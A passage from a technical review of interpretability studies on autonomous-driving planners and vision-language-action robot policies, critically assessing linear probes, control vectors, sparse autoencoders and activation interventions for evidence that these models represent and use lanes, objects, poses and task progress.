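g′ = g + (α / n) Σₛ wₗˢ

Here wₗˢ is the probe's weight vector for cell l at time s, n is the number of such times, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The researchers left the activations for all other vehicles unchanged, ran the remaining layers, and used another probe to read the car's own planned positions from a later layer.

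In some scenes the researchers placed the other vehicle in the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it, and in others they corrected a wrong forecast to see whether the plan improved. The decoded plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for behaviour cloning, 37 of 58 for reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for SMART. The behaviour-cloning model changed its route in 20 of 23 cases that called for it but sped up in only 4 of 15, compared with 11 of 16 for the reinforcement-learning model.

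These results are stronger evidence that the network uses its forecasts than any probe score, because the researchers changed a specific forecast and predicted the effect. However, they did not report how often the plan changes when the push has no relevant meaning. The paper's appendix shows five examples in which they gave the other vehicle a random cell instead of the correct one. The plan stayed the same in two of them. Of the other three plans, one lingered in the same cell, one ended at the wrong destination, and one turned into a zigzag.

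So random cells could also disturb the plan, and five chosen pictures do not establish how often. Pushes at random cells also still follow a direction that the probe associates with a vehicle's position, so they do not test random directions. Jeon and colleagues did not report a count for random directions of the same length. The 36 successes in 59 cases would be strong evidence if random directions had produced the intended change in only 5 cases, but would mean very little if they had done so in 30.

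The experiment also measured a decoded plan rather than the car's movement. The second probe reads this plan from activations in a later layer, and a push could change that reading without changing the steering or acceleration that the model outputs. Running the simulator with actions computed from the altered activations would show whether the car avoids the imaginary vehicle.

### Control vectors for motion forecasts

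Taş and Wagner measured a model's actual output. They studied three transformers that use past motion, a map and traffic light states to predict how road users will move. These models also receive no camera images. Probes read speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user from the activations for past motion. The high accuracy for speed is expected because speed was in the input, but it shows that the models preserved this information in a linear form.

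Taş and Wagner built a control vector for speed by comparing activations for slow and fast road users and extracting the main direction in which they differed. They then added multiples of this vector to the activations of one model, RedMotion, and measured the speeds it forecast. Within a range of 50% faster or slower, the change in speed closely followed the multiple added, with a correlation of 0.988. Refining the vector with a sparse autoencoder raised the correlation to 0.993. General damage to the network would not easily explain such a graded response.

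They also tested whether the vector could correct a known error. They altered the test data so that road users moved at about half their original speed, a change the unmodified model did not account for. Applying the vector at a strength calibrated to halve the forecast speed reduced the average position error of the model's best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17 metres.

The vectors were much less specific than their names suggest. The speed vector was only 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from the vector that turns a pedestrian into a vehicle. Taş and Wagner expected this, since all three are associated with faster motion. But because pushing the model along the speed vector also pushes it almost equally towards "vehicle", the experiment does not show that the model represents speed as a separate variable.

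The results also depended on how the researchers defined slow and fast. The correlation fell to 0.355 when they built the vector from examples at 25 to 50 km/h and examples above 50 km/h. The direction vector also had unexpected effects in a scene with a car turning left. Pushing towards "left" made the forecast show the car accelerating, and a strong push towards "right" made it show the car standing still. Taş and Wagner suggested that the push to the right had cancelled the turn in the car's recorded past, so that the car appeared stationary.

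## Sparse autoencoders on camera-based driving models

A linear probe finds only what a researcher has thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It represents a layer's activations with a few active units from a large learned dictionary. The researcher then works out what each unit, called an SAE feature, responds to. Researchers developed the method on language models and have since applied it to robot policies. Between July and November 2026, three studies applied it, or a variant, to driving models that take camera images.

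### Why single units mix meanings

A network can represent more features of its input than a layer has units by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, single units respond to several unrelated features.

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three things: a car ahead along the direction (1, 0), a red light along (−0.5, 0.87) and a crosswalk along (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes with all three, so it can't be labelled with any one of them. A red light of strength 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.74). Multiplying these by the components of each direction and summing gives −1 for the car, about 2 for the light and −1 for the crosswalk, so keeping only the largest value recovers the red light at the right strength. If a car and a red light both appear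 at strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.74), and the same calculation gives only about 1 for each. The separation therefore works best when few things are present at once.

An SAE has to learn the directions from data. In the TopK version, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x̃, k))

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec z

Here x̃ is the layer's activation vector after centring and scaling. Each row of W_enc gives one feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ as close to x̃ as possible, usually with an extra loss term that revives features that have stopped activating.

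This procedure does not refer to lanes or cars, so if a feature follows cars, the SAE did not get that category from a label. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so an SAE may split one concept among many features or merge two things that usually appear together.

### Two planners that score candidate paths

Motzkus and Bernhard (*Driving the Wrong Way*, 2026) studied two planners, GTRS and iPad, that predict a score for each of many candidate paths and choose the best. They placed the SAE just before the scoring stage, where the planner has one list of numbers per candidate path. A feature at that point can describe the scene, the path, or how well the path fits the scene.

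Neither planner learned from driving actions alone. Their target scores follow NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, give the total as

S = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

where NC scores the avoidance of at-fault collisions, DAC staying within the drivable area, EP progress, TTC the time left before a possible collision, and C comfort. A simulator drives the candidate path through the recording and computes these scores from map data and the recorded movements of other road users. The planner outputs only a score, but its training targets contain information about the road's edges and the positions of vehicles.

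iPad also has two auxiliary heads, small output networks that add training targets. One predicts whether each point on a path is on the road and on the route. The other predicts the corner positions of the first vehicle that the path would hit and the first that it would probably hit. Those corners are close to an object detector's output, and this head reads the same pooled activations as the scorer. Vehicle features just before iPad's scorer could therefore come directly from vehicle labels.

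GTRS, the model in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), has a separate head for each part of the score, and the training targets are ground-truth scores for individual metrics. Drivable-area, driving-direction and lane-keeping scores depend on a map, and collision scores depend on the positions of other road users. A segmentation head, which labels a top-down view of the scene, helps to train GTRS's path generator, but the generator is a separate network from the scorer. *TrajMoE* (2025), which builds on GTRS, also describes training on several scores at once.

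The scorer's image network also retains information from earlier training. Li and colleagues used versions pretrained for 3D object detection (DD3D and StreamPETR) and for depth estimation (Depth Anything). Motzkus and Bernhard did not say which version they analysed, so its vehicle features may come from training as an object detector.

### Features for cars ahead and lane markings

Motzkus and Bernhard named the features by looking at the scenes that activated each one most strongly and by grouping features that tended to activate together. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other road users, and another to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

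A feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active in one scene where the car could turn left or continue straight. It lowered the score of the straight path, as expected of a cue for turning left. The researchers also made saliency maps for individual features, but warned that GTRS's convolutional layers can produce high values in the middle of the image that hide the feature's signal. A feature for lighting or weather would also have no specific location for a map to highlight.

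To link features to the heads, they replaced one feature's activation with its average over the dataset and measured how much each head's output changed. The car-ahead features affected every head, but they affected the two collision-related heads much more for paths likely to hit the car in front than for the paths the planner preferred. This is good evidence that "car-ahead" is the right name, because a car ahead should matter most to the collision score of a path that runs into it.

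One car-ahead feature also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attributed this to a correlation in the training data, where a car close ahead often means an intersection or a traffic light. If so, the planner's score for complying with a light would depend partly on the presence of a car. Their explanation is plausible, but the replacement test measures only the size of each effect. To tell whether a feature raised or lowered a score, they relied on the faster, gradient-based approximation they used to shortlist features. They also chose which links to keep by comparing each effect with the largest one on the same head, so even a head whose output barely changed would show some links.

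### Removing three features

Setting three features to zero in every scene raised the driving score, which combines collisions, road compliance, progress and other measures, from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner without an SAE scored 0.524. The change made the planner more cautious, with drivable-area compliance rising from 0.746 to 0.875, avoidance of at-fault collisions from 0.918 to 0.972, and progress falling from 0.638 to 0.538.

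Some of the gain over the original planner may not come from removing those three features, because inserting an SAE changes the score even when no features are removed. The five TopK dictionaries that Motzkus and Bernhard tried on GTRS scored from 0.418 to 0.552, and the best beat the original planner by 0.028 without any intervention. They did not report the effect of removing three other features, a comparison that would show how unusual the improvement was.

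The experiment also provides little evidence about lanes or objects. The researchers chose one feature because it had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two because they correlated closely with it and also had strong effects. They did not assign any of the three a meaning in the scene. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the result shows that the features are causally relevant but leaves their causal role unknown.

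### What the strongest examples leave out

Looking at the scenes that activate a feature most is a quick way to form a hypothesis about what it represents, but it doesn't provide strong confirmation. If 70% of driving frames show a car ahead, ten frames chosen without regard to cars would all show one about 3% of the time. Among 256 features unrelated to cars, about seven would therefore have a car in all ten of the frames that activate them most. NAVSIM makes such coincidences more likely because it includes several moments from the same drive, so the ten frames may be nearly identical.

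The strongest examples are also weak evidence of a feature's ordinary behaviour. A feature might be active in 10,000 frames, of which 3,000 show a car ahead, in a dataset where 30,000 frames show one. Its precision would be 30% and its recall 10%, for an F1 of 0.15, yet its ten strongest frames might all show cars. Scoring the feature against labels would count the 7,000 false alarms and the 27,000 misses. Labels also fix the concept in advance, while a person looking at ten pictures can choose any property the pictures happen to share.

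Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledged that an SAE does not guarantee that every feature has a clear meaning. They scored their dictionaries against labels only for the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command, which the planner receives as inputs. In the dictionary they chose, the best single feature for each of these had an average correlation of 0.85 with it. They reported no such correlation for lane markings or other vehicles.

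### Clusters that follow the navigation command

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that had fewer extra training signals, with no map or object labels. The planner receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route intent (left, right or straight). It learned from 250,000 samples of Waymo driving data to propose 50 five-second paths and predict how far each would stray from the path the recorded car took.

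Object information could also come from the pretrained vision transformer that processes the image. Training on driving could not change this transformer because it was frozen. The planner's own layers learned to predict depth, with targets from another pretrained network, so some information about the scene's geometry could come from those targets.

The past motion and the route intent enter through a single token called the query. Four transformer blocks update this token with information from the image before the planner turns it into paths. Gagvani and colleagues trained a separate SAE with k = 24 on the query after each block. Each SAE had 384 features, the same as the number of activations in the query.

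Grouping the last block's SAE features by how often they were active together produced four clusters, containing 161 features in total. The grouping excluded features that were active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes. One cluster was most active in left turns, one in right turns, one in slow or stationary scenes with a straight route, and one in fast scenes with a straight route. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy.

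The planner receives the intent command as an input and needs it to choose a path. The high accuracy shows that the SAE preserved this command, but it isn't evidence that the planner recognises turns in the image. Similarly, the clusters for slow and fast driving aren't evidence that the planner estimates speed from the image, because the query also starts with the car's past speed.

To measure how much the features depended on the image, the researchers ran the model on 9,000 images, pairing each with every combination of three route intents and two motion histories, one stationary and one moving at about 6 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the features' variance came from each input.

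| Source of variation | Share of feature variance |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other. A red light, for example, might change the features more when the car is moving than when it has stopped. The image contributes directly or through interactions to about a third of the variance, so the features do more than copy the command and speed. But the percentages depend on the input combinations chosen, some of which would rarely occur on a road, such as a stationary history paired with an image from a moving car. The percentages also don't distinguish between lane lines, vehicles and changes in lighting, which would all count towards the image's share.

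### Editing the picture

Counterfactual image edits isolate the effect of one visual change by keeping the car's history and route intent the same. Gagvani and colleagues used an object detector to describe each scene, a vision-language model to propose a suitable edit, and an image editor to make it. From 1,000 scenes they obtained 615 edited images. The edits turned a green light red in 193 images, added a pedestrian in 145, and added a stop sign in 46. Most of the others changed, added or removed traffic lights. The permitted edits did not include moving a lane line or adding a car.

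In one example, changing a green light to red strongly affected a small set of features and changed the planned path from driving on to a complete stop. Adding a stop sign in another scene changed a different set of features. The planner clearly responds to these objects, but it is less clear that the features represent them, because the SAE reads the query just before the planner produces its paths. A feature that increases when the light turns red might represent the light or the decision to brake. Xiao and colleagues' probe for red lights has the same problem.

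The image editor sometimes changed more than it should have. In one picture it added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. A useful control would be to edit something irrelevant to driving, such as a shop sign, and measure how much the features change, but the researchers did not report one.

They also changed the features directly. For feature i, with activation zᵢ, the edited value was

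zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + α sᵢ)

where sᵢ is a typical scale for that feature and α sets the strength. They decoded the changed features and ran the rest of the planner. Some effects were consistent. In the 64 scenes where feature 137 was naturally most active, increasing it always made the planned path brake harder. Feature 326 moved the end of the path sideways in 95% of its scenes. These features are used by the planner in a measurable way, but their known roles concern the planned movement, not an object or a lane.

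If a feature represents a red light and increases when a light turns red, increasing it by hand should cause braking. Gagvani and colleagues compared how features responded to image edits with how they affected braking, using the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The response and the effect went in the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

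This is weak evidence that individual features link these objects to braking. The planner may stop only when several features change together, and changing them one at a time would then miss most of the effect. In that case, the planner could use information about red lights even if no single SAE feature represents it.

A feature's natural correlations did not always predict its effect on the plan either. Features that accompanied sideways movement in ordinary scenes tended to cause it when increased, with a correlation of 0.686 across features, but for the path's curvature the correlation was −0.289. Increasing a feature that is active on bends may therefore have the opposite effect on the plan from the one its examples suggest.

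### Scoring features against road scenes

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, scored dictionary units against labels for roads and vehicles. They studied DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM, three world models that predict future driving scenes and produce driving actions. They recorded image-patch activations at three layers in each model while it was planning an action. A model has to put the road and cars in the right places to predict a realistic future frame, so these activations could represent both even if learning to drive contributed nothing.

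Besides ordinary SAEs, the team trained block dictionaries, in which each unit has several directions instead of one. A car seen from behind and a car seen from the side may produce related but different activations. An SAE might need separate features for them, while a block can vary within its own small space. With four directions per block, the reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ_b D_b z_b

where D_b holds the block's four directions and z_b its four coefficients. Only 64 of the 1,024 blocks are active for each patch. Tao and colleagues' own version also lets a block contribute to neighbouring patches, and corrects its choice of blocks once by looking at the remaining error. The SAEs in the comparison had 4,096 features and also used 64 per patch. This gave them 64 coefficients against 256 for the blocks, so the block dictionaries had more capacity to describe each patch.

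The labels covered 300 front-camera images from 50 drives in four cities. Software produced them from maps and existing object detectors, and the team computed all scores against these labels, including any mistakes in them. The team chose units and fitted readouts on 232 images, then tested them on 66 images from other drives.

The table gives results averaged over the nine layers for Tao and colleagues' block dictionary, which was trained on 800 scenes. Location tasks use F1 for the overlapping area. The other tasks use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

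| Task | Score | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the road surface | 0.65 | 65 images |
| Locate cars | 0.32 | 57 images |
| Locate trucks and buses | 0.23 | 36 images |
| Locate traffic lights | 0.05 | 10 images |
| Is one vehicle ahead of another? | 0.84 | 130 pairs |
| Is one vehicle to the left of another? | 0.95 | 120 pairs |
| Is a vehicle in a given lane? | 0.71 | 582 pairs |
| Are two vehicles in the same lane? | 0.78 | 54 pairs |
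| Is the light red or green? | 0.66 | 17 lights |
| Is the car stationary or moving? | 0.80 | 202 cars |

An eleventh task was to determine whether one vehicle was ahead of another in the same lane. It had only five positive examples, and the F1 score was 0.36.

### What the location scores mean

For each location task, Tao and colleagues searched the whole dictionary for the single unit whose activity best matched the labelled region. Across all seven dictionary types and both training set sizes, the mean F1 for the four targets ranged from about 0.17 to 0.35. Roads were much easier to locate than the other targets.

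The road score of 0.65 may partly reflect position, because roads occupy roughly the same part of every front-camera image. If the road covered 40% of the image, marking the entire image as road would score 0.57. The team mentioned such baselines, including fixed spatial templates, but did not report their scores. Rearranging how the chosen block contributed to neighbouring patches lowered the road score from 0.65 to 0.51. This suggests that the learned arrangement helped, but it does not rule out that the unit mainly marks the road's usual position.

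The traffic-light score may be misleadingly low because the patches are large. DriveWAM divides the image into 14 columns and 8 rows. If that grid covers the full 1920 by 1080 pixels, each patch is about 137 pixels wide and 135 high. A unit that selected exactly the right patch for a light measuring 30 by 80 pixels would score only 0.23, because most of the patch would count as a false alarm. The same problem affects distant cars.

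The scores can also be too high, since the team tested each unit only on images that contained its target. A car unit would therefore not be penalized for being equally active on empty roads. The scores are still much stronger evidence than a set of striking examples, because the researchers chose each unit and its threshold before testing it on new drives.

For the relation and state tasks, the readout took the location of each vehicle, lane or light from the labels, averaged the reconstructed activations inside that region, and applied a linear model. It used the combined output of all the dictionary units, so it resembles a linear probe more than a test of single features. A score of 0.95 for "left" does not mean that the model found two cars and compared their positions, because the labels supplied those positions. Activations may also contain information about where each patch lies in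 the image, which would make left and right easy to read. The team reported no baseline probes on raw pixels or an untrained model.

More accurate reconstruction did not always mean better agreement with the labels. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns a series of nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations less accurately than the ordinary SAE but had a higher average score on the eleven tasks. Motzkus and Bernhard's dictionary reproduced 99.5% of the variance in GTRS's activations, but this is likewise only weak evidence that its features are named correctly.

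### Avoiding two trucks

Tao and colleagues then used the location scores to find blocks that might change a dangerous plan. They selected 16 cases in which a model's four-second plan would hit another vehicle in simulation, and searched for an edit that avoided the collision by varying the block, direction, strength and image region. Eleven of the 16 edits avoided an at-fault collision in all three runs with different random noise, and six also passed every check on driving quality.

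The team studied two SimWAM cases most closely. In one, they added a direction within block 460, the best block in its layer for locating cars. The car then approached a box truck more slowly and avoided it, with almost no sideways movement. In the other, they removed the contribution of block 952, which was associated with roads, and the car slowed and took a different path around a delivery truck. Both edits worked in all three runs.

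The first change was 10.3 times as large as the layer's original activations, and the second was 2.5 times as large. Removing a block can change the activations this much because the blocks' contributions partly cancel. After edits of this size, the activations may be unlike anything the model normally produces, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of how it uses the same blocks on an ordinary drive.

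As a control, the team tested three random directions within block 460. The collision still happened with each of them, so a large disturbance was not enough to prevent it. But the researchers had chosen the successful direction on another scene because it made the car slow down. Its success confirms that the direction slows the car, but does not establish that the model now perceives a nearer or more important truck. The edit also worked when they applied it outside the truck's region, and changing a different block avoided the same collision.

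For block 952, one of three random rotations also avoided the truck. The block's natural activity is better evidence that it carries relevant information. In 122 other scenes, the block was more active when vehicles covered less of the car's lane in the image, with a correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.45 after adjusting for the recording and for the areas of lanes, roads and vehicles. If the block signals a clear lane, removing it should make the planner more cautious, and it did. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to showing that a driving model uses a combined representation of lanes and vehicles, but it rests on one scene selected after an extensive search.

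### Lanes and objects by grade

The studies support different claims about the three grades of representation, and none provides strong evidence of all three for the same lane or object.

| Study | Decodable | Explicit | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motzkus and Bernhard | No scores for lanes or vehicles | Features named from examples, including cars ahead and lane markings | Car-ahead features affect path scores, especially for collisions |
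| Gagvani and colleagues | No scores for lanes or vehicles | Features respond to edited lights, stop signs and pedestrians, but may stand for braking | Features change the plan, with a weak link to what they respond to |
| Tao and colleagues | Relations and states readable when labels supply the regions | Single units locate roads moderately well and cars less well | Large edits to selected blocks avoid some collisions |

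The evidence is better for vehicles than for lanes. Motzkus and Bernhard's car-ahead features have the effect their name suggests, and Tao and colleagues measured how well single units locate cars. The evidence for lanes consists of a feature named after yellow markings, a group named after intersections and markings, and a readout that can often identify a vehicle's lane when given the positions of both. The road-surface task is closer to finding the drivable area than to finding lane boundaries.

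Tao and colleagues' labels already include 6,993 lane boundaries taken from maps, although some of these boundaries have no painted line. A researcher could use these labels to test whether any dictionary unit follows the left or right boundary, and whether a readout can recover the lane's width as well as its centre. It would be especially useful to repeat the test on Gagvani and colleagues' planner, which was never trained on map or object labels.

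## Probes and interventions in vision-language-action robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually has no feature points that can be drawn on the image, only thousands of activations in each layer. Researchers have used the same linear probes and sparse autoencoders as for driving networks to find out what it represents.

A perception stage for manipulation would supply each object's identity, its pose, its spatial relations to other objects, and whether the gripper is holding it. Relations and grasp state are symbolic, true-or-false facts, such as "the bowl is on the plate", while pose is geometric and measured in centimetres and degrees. Evidence that a network represents one kind is only weak evidence that it represents the other, since knowing that a bowl is on a plate is not enough to work out where the gripper should close.

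### From an instruction to a movement

OpenVLA is an open-source vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, trained on nearly a million real-robot demonstrations. An image encoder turns the camera picture into tokens, and the words of an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" become tokens too. All of these pass through Llama 2, a language model with 32 layers, where each token takes in information from earlier ones. The model then outputs seven action tokens, which specify the changes in the hand's position and orientation and the gripper's movement. Each action token represents one of 256 bins, according to *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). If a value can range from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide.

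In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) mainly studied a second design, π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Its backbone, PaliGemma, processes the images and the instruction in 18 layers. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the backbone's intermediate results through attention. Like Diffusion Policy, it refines random numbers into movements, here using 10 rounds of refinement to produce a plan for the next 50 time steps. In the simulations, the robot carried out the first five time steps of each plan before the model received a new image.

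Both models had a backbone pretrained on images and text, so finding a representation of an object in their activations does not show that robot training produced it.

### Symbolic facts in OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tested whether OpenVLA's activations contain the facts a symbolic planner would need. They used ten tasks from the robot simulator LIBERO, in which the robot had to pick up a black bowl from a described place, such as "next to the ramekin", and put it on a plate. They recorded five successful episodes per task and saved 4,096 activations per frame from each of 33 layers (the embedding layer and Llama 2's 32 layers).

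Software labeled every frame using the simulator's state. The labels covered 224 object facts, such as whether a bowl was left of the plate or a drawer was open, and 12 action facts about what the gripper held and which object the hand should move towards next. Each layer had one probe for object facts and one for action facts, for 66 probes in total. Each probe estimated all its facts at once, turning one weighted sum per fact into a probability. The researchers averaged accuracy over all facts of the same kind, such as every "left of" fact.

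Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers and clearly lower in the embedding layer. Lu and colleagues had expected object facts to be readable in earlier layers than action facts, but found no such order.

These scores are hard to interpret without baselines. Lu and colleagues removed facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of training frames, but always answering "false" would still score 95% on a fact that was true in 5% of frames. They reported no such majority-class score, and no probes of an untrained network or of the original Llama 2.

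The embedding layer may partly fill this gap. Its tokens have not yet exchanged any information, so if the saved vector came from a text token that ends every prompt, it was identical in every frame, and the probe could only guess each fact's more common value. In that case, the later layers clearly beat the majority baseline.

The test data also contained little that was new. Lu and colleagues split the data by whole episodes, but the same objects appeared in every task, and only the two black bowls changed their starting places. A probe could therefore work out most of the facts by identifying the task, perhaps from the instruction alone, and estimating how far the robot had got. The researchers acknowledged that the lack of variety made probing much easier and might have hidden differences between layers.

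The study is therefore moderate evidence that OpenVLA explicitly represents symbolic facts in familiar simulated scenes. The team passed the probes' answers to DIARC, a separate reasoning system, which could then detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in a drawer. They did not test whether OpenVLA itself uses these facts.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) better separates the instruction from the scene by keeping the picture and the robot's starting position fixed while changing the instruction, for example from picking up the ketchup to picking up the milk. Each of its ten scenes has six possible targets, so a probe that only recognised the scene would find the target one time in six. It tests π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning. This design alone cannot show that a model has found the milk in the picture, because a probe could read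 the word "milk" from the instruction.

OpenVLA's activations may also contain information about how scenes change. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) probed for the difference between the embeddings of successive states. Probes on intermediate layers predicted this difference better than probes on the embeddings did, and results from an earlier version of the model tentatively suggest that this ability grows with training. But the difference combines everything that changed between states, so the result doesn't show which objects or positions the model tracks.

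### Reading the position of a mug

Geometry is closer to what a pose estimator outputs. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, probed OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight movements at once. A small network called the action head computes these movements from the last layer's activations. They studied one simulated task, in which the robot had to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate. They collected 788 states from 50 starting layouts and tested the probes on episodes not used to fit them.

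The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The first column of scores is for the mug's current position. The other two compare two kinds of probe on predicting how that position changes after a given robot movement.

| Coordinate | Current position | Change, state and movement added | Change, state and movement multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, x | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
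| White mug, y | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| White mug, height | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, x | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, y | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

If a mug's position had a standard deviation of 5 cm, an R² of 0.58 would leave a typical error of about 3.2 cm, and 0.87 would leave about 1.8 cm. Horizontal positions can be decoded, but perhaps not accurately enough to guide a grasp. The high scores for height may be misleading. A mug's height changes mainly when the robot lifts it, so a probe could predict it from the hand's height and whether the gripper is closed.

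That shortcut would fail if the arm and the object moved independently. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes their positions independent by moving the simulated arm to ten random positions per scene and pairing each with five object placements. The target object's position was easiest to decode from the instruction tokens at layer 21. An instruction such as "pick up the bowl" does not give the bowl's coordinates, so earlier layers must have moved that information from the image into the instruction tokens.

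Jeong and colleagues probed the mugs' positions but not their orientations, so their results do not show whether the model represents which way a handle points. There appears to be no published probe of object pose (position and orientation) or keypoints in diffusion policies without a language model. The policy that Lips and colleagues trained would be useful for calibrating such a probe. It receives keypoints as separate tokens and averages the processed tokens into a single vector before computing the movement. If a probe could not recover the keypoints from that vector, its failure on an image-based policy would not show that the policy lacks them.

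### Predicting and changing what the robot does

The last two columns of the table test whether the activations help to predict what a movement will do. Raising the hand by 5 cm lifts a mug if the gripper is holding it and does nothing to it otherwise. A probe that adds a fixed effect for each movement can't express this, so Jeong and colleagues also fitted one that multiplies the state by the movement:

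ŷ = z · a + z · M s(u)

Here z is a compressed version of the activations, u is the candidate movement, and s(u) is a list of numbers summarising u. The vector a decodes the current position, and the matrix M determines how the effect of the movement depends on the state. For mug heights after a movement, R² was 0.64 and 0.62 with the first term alone, and 0.95 and 0.96 with both terms.

OpenVLA-OFT's activations evidently contain the information needed to predict an action's effect. But the researchers supplied the candidate movement and fitted the calculation that predicts its effect, so the result does not show that the model itself compares the outcomes of different movements before choosing one.

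They then tried to raise seven quantities by changing the activations that enter the action head. One direction was the change in activations that would produce a movement that, according to the probe, raises the quantity. Another, which they called static, was the probe's direction for the quantity's current value. All changes were equally large, at most 4% of the size of the activations. The table gives the median difference in millimetres between the results of the strongest change meant to raise the quantity and the strongest meant to lower it, over 20 states per quantity.

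| Quantity to raise | Through the action head | Static direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand height | +9.8 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| White mug height | +12.9 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Yellow-and-white mug height | +11.2 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Closeness of white mug to its plate | +11.9 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of yellow-and-white mug to its plate | +12.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| Closeness of hand to white mug | +8.9 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
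| Closeness of hand to yellow-and-white mug | +9.3 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

The first method worked in 138 of 140 states. When the team applied it repeatedly for 2.4 seconds to bring the hand closer to the white mug, the final distance fell from 11.8 to 9 cm. Applying it in the opposite direction increased the distance to 20 cm. When the researchers tried to steer the robot towards the other mug, its path shifted by a few centimetres, but it still headed for the white one.

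This is good evidence that the probe predicts the effects of movements correctly. It is weaker evidence that the policy uses the mug's position, because the method works backwards from the action head to find whichever activations produce the desired movement. The action head computes the movement from these activations alone, so changing them was bound to change the movement.

The static direction is more relevant to whether the policy uses these positions, and the negative results may be evidence that it does. Jeong and colleagues counted the direction as a failure because it often moved a quantity the wrong way, but a policy that uses the positions could respond that way, just as a heater does less when its thermostat's sensor is warmed. If the activations indicate that the white mug is already closer to its plate, such a policy should carry the mug less far, and the median effect was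 −11.3 mm. However, the yellow-and-white mug moved slightly in the opposite direction, and the hand's distance from the white mug did not change. These results are too inconsistent to establish that the policy uses the positions, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment with the expected sign stated in advance.

### Task progress before and after robot training

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, included a comparison that Lu and colleagues lacked. They trained linear probes to predict how much of a task remained:

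ζ = 1 − t/T

where t is the current time step and T is the length of a successful episode. The value falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end and requires no human labels. On successful simulated episodes, a probe of π0.5 reached an R² of 0.83. The same kind of probe on PaliGemma without robot training reached 0.69.

Robot training therefore made progress easier to read, but the general image and text model already achieved most of the score. The researchers had fine-tuned π0.5 on the simulated tasks, so the gain may come from practice on those tasks instead of robot training in general. Progress is also not a property of objects. Much of it may be predictable from the arm's position, because even a robot that ignored the objects would pass through the usual arm positions in the usual order.

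The probe's usefulness for detecting failures suggests that it captures more than elapsed time. An alarm goes off when the predicted share of the task remaining is too far above the share expected at that moment. In simulation, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm caught 64% of failed episodes by the time they ended.

The team also ran it on a real Franka arm, with 20 episodes for each of six tasks. For stacking blocks, frames after a failure scored higher than normal frames in 87% of comparisons. For pouring coffee beans, the figure was 26%, which is worse than chance. The average across the six tasks is 72%, although the paper gives 78%. The team read the progress variable from the robot's policy without changing it, so the experiment does not test whether the policy uses that variable.

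Fine-tuning can also make a policy's upcoming action easier to decode. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the backbone of its best model predicted the correct action with an R² of up to 0.60. A probe for "the gripper should move towards the plate" might therefore succeed by decoding the planned movement, without using a separate representation of the goal.

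### Features for grasping and carrying

Swann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA, after averaging all of a layer's tokens into one vector per time step. This averaging loses much of the information about position, as it did in the study of small vision-language models. They called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised if it was tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task.

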